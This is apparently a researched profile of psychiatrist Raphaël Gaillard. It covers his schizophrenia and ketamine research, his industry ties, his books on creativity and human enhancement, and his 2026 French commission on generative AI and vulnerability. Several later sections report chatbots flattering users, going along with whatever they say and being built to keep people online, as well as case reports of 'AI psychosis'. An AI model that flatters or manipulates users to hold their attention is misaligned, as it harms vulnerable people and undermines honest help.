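The 2017 review connects this work with Gaillard's earlier research on masked words. Its first author, Lucie Berkovitch, worked in the same brain-imaging unit as Dehaene, and Gaillard is the last author, a position usually held by a senior researcher. They argue that people with schizophrenia process unseen information normally but have difficulty bringing information into consciousness.

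Much of the evidence comes from masking experiments. In one, a digit appeared for 16 milliseconds and a mask followed after a variable delay. Patients needed a longer delay than healthy people to see the digit. But when they had to say whether a second number was larger or smaller than five, an unseen digit on the same side of five sped up their answers as much as it did healthy people's. Some healthy relatives of patients also have a raised threshold for masked images, which suggests that medication isn't the cause.

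A raised threshold could mean that the signal from the eyes is too weak, or that the brain doesn't amplify it enough. Berkovitch and colleagues favour the second explanation. They describe an experiment in which patients and healthy people saw masked numbers while either concentrating on them or doing another difficult task. The two groups' brain responses were indistinguishable when they were distracted by the other task. When they concentrated on the numbers, attention boosted the patients' responses less, and the late, widespread wave that accompanies conscious perception was much smaller in the patients.

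In simulations of the global workspace, NMDA receptors carry the amplifying signals that travel back from higher areas, while faster receptors carry the first wave forward. Faulty NMDA receptors could therefore impair conscious access while sparing unconscious processing. The review also proposes a mechanism for delusions. A patient's brain might unconsciously register that a belief is wrong while the conscious belief stays the same. The mismatch would keep producing a sense that something needs explaining, and the patient would keep looking for explanations.

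Some researchers question whether unconscious processing is normal in schizophrenia. *Is Schizophrenia a Disorder of Consciousness?* presents evidence that patients have trouble following events smoothly from one moment to the next, at an automatic level they can't observe in themselves. In *The neural correlates of the visual consciousness in schizophrenia*, 15 patients had a higher detection threshold than 19 healthy people, as the review would predict. But the patients also failed to activate a large brain network when they saw nothing consciously. Weaker activity doesn't prove that processing failed, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all processing below the threshold is intact.

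Others see schizophrenia as a disorder of attention. *Hallucinations*, a theoretical paper, considers this compatible with a problem of conscious access, and cites a finding that the threshold varies with the condition of the brain's long-distance connections. The two views are close, because the review also attributes the problem to poor amplification by attention.

Berkovitch and colleagues leave open whether ketamine is a proper model of the illness. They propose testing this directly by giving healthy people the drug and checking whether their threshold rises while their response to hidden images stays normal. The 2015 and 2022 studies can't answer this question because both used clearly visible images.

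### Depression and industry ties

Neither ketamine experiment tested the drug as a treatment. Both studied its effects during the infusion, in volunteers with no psychiatric illness. Ketamine can relieve depression for days after it has worn off, so the relief must depend on more than the temporary block. Doctors can learn very little about who will benefit, or for how long, from an hour of hasty decisions in healthy people.

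Gaillard's department assesses patients with treatment-resistant depression. One option for them is esketamine, a nasal spray containing one of the two mirror-image forms of the ketamine molecule. The volunteers in Cambridge and Paris received ketamine containing both forms.

Janssen, the company that developed the spray, has paid Gaillard as a member of its scientific advisory board. He declared this in 2017 and again in 2022. His other declared ties cover much of the psychiatric drug industry:

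| Type of tie | Declared in 2017 | Declared in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific advisory boards | Janssen, Lundbeck, Roche, Takeda | The same four, and SOBI |
| Research support | Lilly, Servier | Servier |
| Company ownership | None listed | Co-founder and shareholder of Regstem |

He has also consulted or spoken for a longer list of companies, including AstraZeneca, Otsuka and Sanofi. These links have little bearing on the 2022 experiment, because public and charitable money funded it, including a donation to Gaillard from the association Schizo-oui. They matter more when he speaks about treatments, especially esketamine, which is sold by a company that has paid him.

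## How did he come to write about artificial intelligence, and what does he argue?

Gaillard came to artificial intelligence through an older question in psychiatry about why mental illness is so common. He thinks humans are vulnerable to it because their brains are so powerful. He developed the idea in a 2022 book about madness and creativity, and in 2024 he applied it to AI and brain implants.

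An opinion piece in Le Quotidien du Médecin, from 2017 or soon after, already contained much of the argument. A philosopher wrote it with a professor of psychiatry at Paris Descartes who headed a department at Sainte-Anne. The professor was very probably Gaillard, because the posts match and he later reused the piece's line that the brain sometimes cannot bear itself. The piece responded to Elon Musk, who had launched Neuralink to connect brains to computers, and to Laurent Alexandre's successful book *La Guerre des intelligences*. Neuralink and the book both reflected the hope that people could hold out against AI by enhancing their own minds.

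Many critics feared that only the rich could afford enhancement. Gaillard and the philosopher predicted a deeper split, between people whose minds could bear it and people whom it would make ill.

### Madness and creativity

*Un coup de hache dans la tête* (2022) takes its title from Diderot, who wrote that great artists have a little axe-blow in the head. Aristotle, the Romantics and the Surrealists all thought something similar. Gaillard objects because on the ward he sees illness hamper his patients and make them suffer. He looks instead for the link to creativity in their parents, children and siblings.

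His evidence includes Nordic family studies by Jon Karlsson and Simon Kyaga, as Ory told the Académie. In Iceland, Karlsson found that relatives of people with psychosis appeared in the national *Who's Who* more often than expected. In Sweden, Kyaga and colleagues used national registers to study the occupations of about 300,000 people treated for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression, and their relatives. In 2011 they reported that healthy siblings of people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder were more likely than other Swedes to work in the arts or sciences, but siblings of people with depression were not.

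Gaillard's explanation is genetic. Siblings share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so a patient's healthy sister may carry some of the same variants. If those variants make her thinking a little looser, she may get the originality without the illness. Gaillard concludes that madness and creativity are related but that neither is a form of the other.

The Swedish results only partly fit this, because people with bipolar disorder also held creative jobs more often than average. Siblings usually share a childhood home as well as genes, and a family that values music or books could encourage its healthy children to do such work. Job titles are also a crude measure of creativity, since they include university lecturers who do little original work but leave out talented amateurs.

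In the book, Gaillard then turns from families to the human species. He writes that distant neurons in monkeys synchronise in a way that keeps their exchanges reliable. Human neurons exchange more information, but less reliably. He sees the same trade-off in language, which lets people build endless sentences from a limited stock of words. This allows them to imagine things that are not there, but someone who can picture an absent object can also lose track of which objects are real.

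This is an appealing account of why humans as a whole are vulnerable, but it does not explain why one person falls ill and another does not. To explain that, researchers would need to show that people whose neurons are less reliable but have more capacity are both more inventive and more often ill, which a comparison between humans and monkeys cannot show.

### Joining with machines

In *L'homme augmenté*, Gaillard (2024) applied the idea to technology. He begins by rejecting the view that humans and AI are rivals. According to the summary in the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense, the French defence ministry's digital library, the task is to join with AI successfully. Gaillard calls this joining "hybridation" and expects people to use AI as they use smartphones, everywhere and all the time, perhaps eventually inside the body.

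In an interview with Premer, *Moins on est connectés après l’avoir été, mieux on se sent…*, Gaillard distinguished weak hybridisation, which people already have with their phones, from strong hybridisation, which requires a brain implant. Such implants are one kind of brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain activity into commands for a machine or stimulates the brain directly. For example, electrodes pick up the signals a paralysed person produces when trying to write, and software turns them into text on a screen.

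Much of the book surveys this field. Futuribles' *L'Homme augmenté*, a review in a French journal of futures studies, lists implants that restore movement, speech and memory, and methods for dulling unpleasant memories. Gaillard also covers the drugs people take to think faster, from coffee to Ritalin, and the psychedelics he considers useful in deep depression. He discusses sleep too, including research suggesting that AI systems also need rest periods so that learning a new task does not erase an old one.

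Gaillard argues that repair and enhancement lie on a continuum, because a device that helps a patient could in principle help a healthy person. This is true of some drugs but less obvious for implants. Restoring a paralysed man's ability to type does not show that the same operation would give anyone else more than a keyboard does. Gaillard allows for part of this objection. As Futuribles notes, repairs involve only part of the brain, so any enhancement of a healthy person would be narrow.

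### The price of a stronger brain

Gaillard told Le Quotidien du médecin that a brain as complex as ours has "bugs", which people experience as mental disorders. He therefore predicted, without hedging, that enhancing the brain further with technology will increase the incidence of those disorders.

The conclusion does not follow from the family studies. They concern inherited differences that predate computers, and they show at most that some of the genes behind illness also have benefits. Phones and implants add ability in a different way. They might cause illness, but researchers would have to study people who use them to find out.

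Gaillard was much more careful with Premer about whether technology harms young people's mental health. He said that anxiety and depression had doubled among 12- to 25-year-olds in ten years, and that better detection could not explain the whole increase. He explained that to prove a cause, researchers need two groups that differ only in their exposure to it. He conceded that there was no incontestable proof that technology was responsible, and named other possible causes, including ultra-processed food, hormone-disrupting chemicals and fear about the climate and war.

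He still thinks the case is strong. In Spain, young people's mental health worsened as high-speed fibre reached different regions. This comparison is more useful than asking unhappy teenagers how long they spend online, because teenagers do not decide when fibre arrives. But regions that get fibre early may differ in other ways. He thinks the best evidence is that people feel better when they disconnect, though they know they have disconnected and may expect to feel better. These findings are about the internet, so we can learn little from them about implants or chatbots.

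The closest thing to a test of his prediction for chatbots is a set of case reports. *Reports of ‘AI psychosis’ in patients are emerging* (Hudon, 2026) describes media accounts of people with psychotic symptoms in which ChatGPT features prominently. Hudon, a psychiatrist, notes that "AI psychosis" is shorthand, not a formal diagnosis, and treats whether chatbots can trigger or worsen psychosis in vulnerable people as an open question. A case report cannot settle this, because the person may have turned to the chatbot as a result of psychosis that was already developing.

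### Writing as the first hybridisation

The book's central hypothesis, which according to Ory appears around page 245, is more hopeful: humanity has already been through one such joining, with writing and reading. Writing meant putting knowledge outside oneself, and reading meant taking it back in. Gaillard calls books "the first external hard drive". Each reader could draw on what others had learned, and the change was so large that historians use it to separate history from prehistory. Since that joining went well, he suggests, it can prepare people for the next one, and he wants the humanities to regain their place in education.

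He admits that reading can harm people. Emma Bovary kills herself after dreaming of her life as a romance, and Don Quixote fights windmills because he has read too many tales of chivalry. But both are fictional, and Gaillard considers reading a great success overall.

That success is hard to reconcile with his own prediction. If every enhancement of the human mind brings mental illness, writing, which was an enormous enhancement, should have brought a great deal of it, and he offers no evidence that it did. Perhaps it did and nobody was counting. Otherwise, some enhancements bring little mental illness, and the question is whether AI is one of them.

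Gaillard defines hybridisation as two steps, depositing knowledge and taking it back in. With a book, the reader has to do the second step, because nobody learns from a book without reading it. A student who hands in an essay written by a chatbot skips that step, so by Gaillard's definition this is hardly hybridisation. A student who argues with the chatbot and then writes the essay alone comes much closer. Gaillard calls the idea that keen readers handle AI better a hypothesis. A school could test it, but he has not reported such a test.

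### Did reading make ChatGPT intelligent?

Gaillard also uses AI to argue for the value of reading. He told Le Quotidien du médecin that a network of artificial neurons could have become intelligent by looking at millions of images, but ChatGPT became intelligent by reading millions of pages. He called this the most powerful demonstration so far of what reading does to a brain. In its summary of *L'Homme augmenté*, the publisher goes further and promises scientific proof, at last, of why reading makes people more intelligent.

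He is right about where these systems start. Developers first train a language model on a huge quantity of text by having it predict what comes next and adjusting the network after its errors. Most of its general knowledge comes from this stage. But by 2026, developers also train leading models on images and sound. They use people's ratings to shape the answers, then give the models large numbers of problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and reinforce whatever worked.

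The inference from language models to human readers is weaker still. Children understand speech and reason about the world for years before they can read, and no human could read a language model's training text in a lifetime. The success of these models shows how much information text contains, but studies of children are needed to show whether reading more makes a child more intelligent. Gaillard's own early experiments do not answer that question either, since they showed how the brain recognises a written word.

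An essay in La Vie des idées (2025) questions whether formal neural networks should be treated as artificial brains. It suggests asking instead how the new industries of algorithms and language will change our brains. It cites Maryanne Wolf, who studies reading and has argued that the move from print to screens alters the brain's connections. Gaillard would presumably welcome the essay's question, since it is the main subject of his book.

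### Doctors, students and stories

Gaillard applies the same reasoning to medical training. He objects to multiple-choice examinations partly because they skip steps. He told Le Quotidien du médecin that doctors will use AI every day but need solid knowledge of their own to find their way, including knowledge they will later forget. He pointed out that nobody puts an AI system into service before training it, and saw no reason to treat students differently.

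Gaillard sees benefits in the tools. He called it fantastic that a second-year student can now hear every abnormal heart sound in a few clicks, where students once followed a ward round with fifteen others, hoping for a turn with the stethoscope. But on the ward, students heard the sound in a patient who had a particular disease and a story to tell, and he wants them to keep that connection. He also had a practical reason for teaching them to write good case notes, since AI will have to work from those notes.

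Patients arrive having already consulted ChatGPT, and Gaillard thinks the doctor's job is increasingly to organize what they have found and put it in context. When the newspaper asked whether machines were overtaking doctors in empathy, he agreed that they simulate it very convincingly, but said that a good doctor also helps patients turn their lives into a story that makes sense, and does so face to face.

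A chatbot can also produce a plausible life story, so his answer must depend on the meeting. This seems to be what Gaillard means in *L'Homme augmenté* when he writes, in a line Ory quotes, that the trouble with AI is "not the absence of a soul but the absence of a body". He sees medicine as tied to bodies and their vulnerability, and a machine cannot fall ill. The idea is attractive and sensibly avoids arguing about souls. A trial could look into the separate question of whether patients recover better with someone who could fall ill.

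He told Premer that teachers urgently need to stop AI from doing all the groundwork for pupils. He suggested setting tests in class instead of homework, or marking how pupils develop their ideas for a presentation rather than the final result, which they too often leave to an AI. He also said that states might ban social media for children under 15 or 16.

### Confiding in a chatbot

In 2025 Gaillard spoke to *Le Monde* about people who confide in chatbots, in an interview that *Artificial Intelligence as confidant* (Labourdette, 2025) quotes and criticises. He compared their bond with the chatbot to transference, the attachment that patients form to a psychoanalyst, and called it very comfortable because the machine will often go along with whatever the user says. He also saw a benefit in chatbots, which are cheap and immediately available and can help young people who are suffering to confide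 for the first time.

Benoît Labourdette, who writes about digital culture, objects that this kind of criticism idealises human relationships. He points out that families can silence a child they have abused, and that patients can become dependent on therapists too. He thinks people may speak more freely to a machine because it is not human. This is a fair point, since the alternative for many people may be a hostile family or a long waiting list. But he gives no evidence from patients for his claim that chatbots rebuild people's confidence and heal old wounds.

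### The 2026 commission

Gaillard has since moved from commentary to policy advice. On 20 February 2026 Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, asked the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a government advisory council, to set up a commission on generative AI and vulnerability. Gaillard co-chaired it with Amine Benyamina, an addiction psychiatrist, and Serena Villata, an AI researcher. Its nine members held 55 hearings and delivered 18 recommendations to President Macron on 10 November, according to the Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026).

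The commission's first worry was mental skills. "Since we delegate skills to it, we don't acquire them," Gaillard said in Blick's *L'IA vous flatte pour monétiser votre cerveau, selon un psychiatre* (2026), an AFP report. He added that this was a problem for everyone, not just the young. In 2024 he had predicted a different harm, mental illness, which is much harder to measure than lost practice at writing.

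Even so, one of the figures used to support it is shaky. *Protéger sans empêcher*, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's web page presenting the report, cites MIT researchers for the claim that using chatbots to write reduces "cognitive amplitude" by 55%. This appears to refer to a 2025 experiment in which 54 volunteers wrote essays while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers measured how strongly signals at different electrodes were related, and a 55% drop in that measure does not mean that people thought 55% less. People who get help with an essay may just have less to do.

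The commission's other concerns include emotional dependence, sexual deepfakes and the quality of information. It found that 16% of French people had used generative AI to help decide their vote in the latest municipal elections. Gaillard warned of a "democratic weakening" and described chatbots as always available and aimed only at keeping the user online. That last remark is too sweeping, because some companies earn their money from subscriptions and business customers, and a heading in the full report published by the Élysée describes the industry's business models as still under construction.

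The commission aims its recommendations mainly at companies, because it thinks users and their families should not carry the burden of protection. Experts from several disciplines would have to assess the risks of a consumer system before a company could sell it, according to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026). The commission also wants independent assessments after release, strict limits on flattery and excessively human-like design, and stronger protection for minors. Regulators and approved researchers would get access to data on how companies train and make money from their models, and on how people use them. France could not impose all of these measures alone, since European Union law governs much of the AI market.

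Gaillard now favours fairly firm regulation. He is concerned about dangers to the people who use AI and to their society. Musk defended Neuralink as the only way to avoid domination by machines, and Gaillard replied in *L'Homme augmenté* by discussing what merging with them would do to the mind. He did not estimate how likely domination was. The commission's chapters on risk likewise cover thinking, attachment, privacy, abuse, discrimination and democratic debate, but leave out the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI.

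### Reception and a third book

Reviewers have mostly praised Gaillard as a writer. Couchepin (2022) found that he treated the old theme of madness and creativity in a fresh way. The Futuribles reviewer thought him particularly well placed to judge Musk's project and called his prose very clear and satisfying. Ory considered the second essay more ambitious than the first and admired his gift for a phrase. But this gift can mislead readers of *L'Homme augmenté*, who could mistake a line such as "our brain can no longer bear itself" for a finding.

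In May 2025 Ory said that Gaillard was working on a third book, about how uncertainty affects the mind and leads people to adopt beliefs that make them feel less uncertain. His ketamine research with Valentin Wyart has the same theme, so this book, unlike the first two, would be about a question on which he has run experiments.
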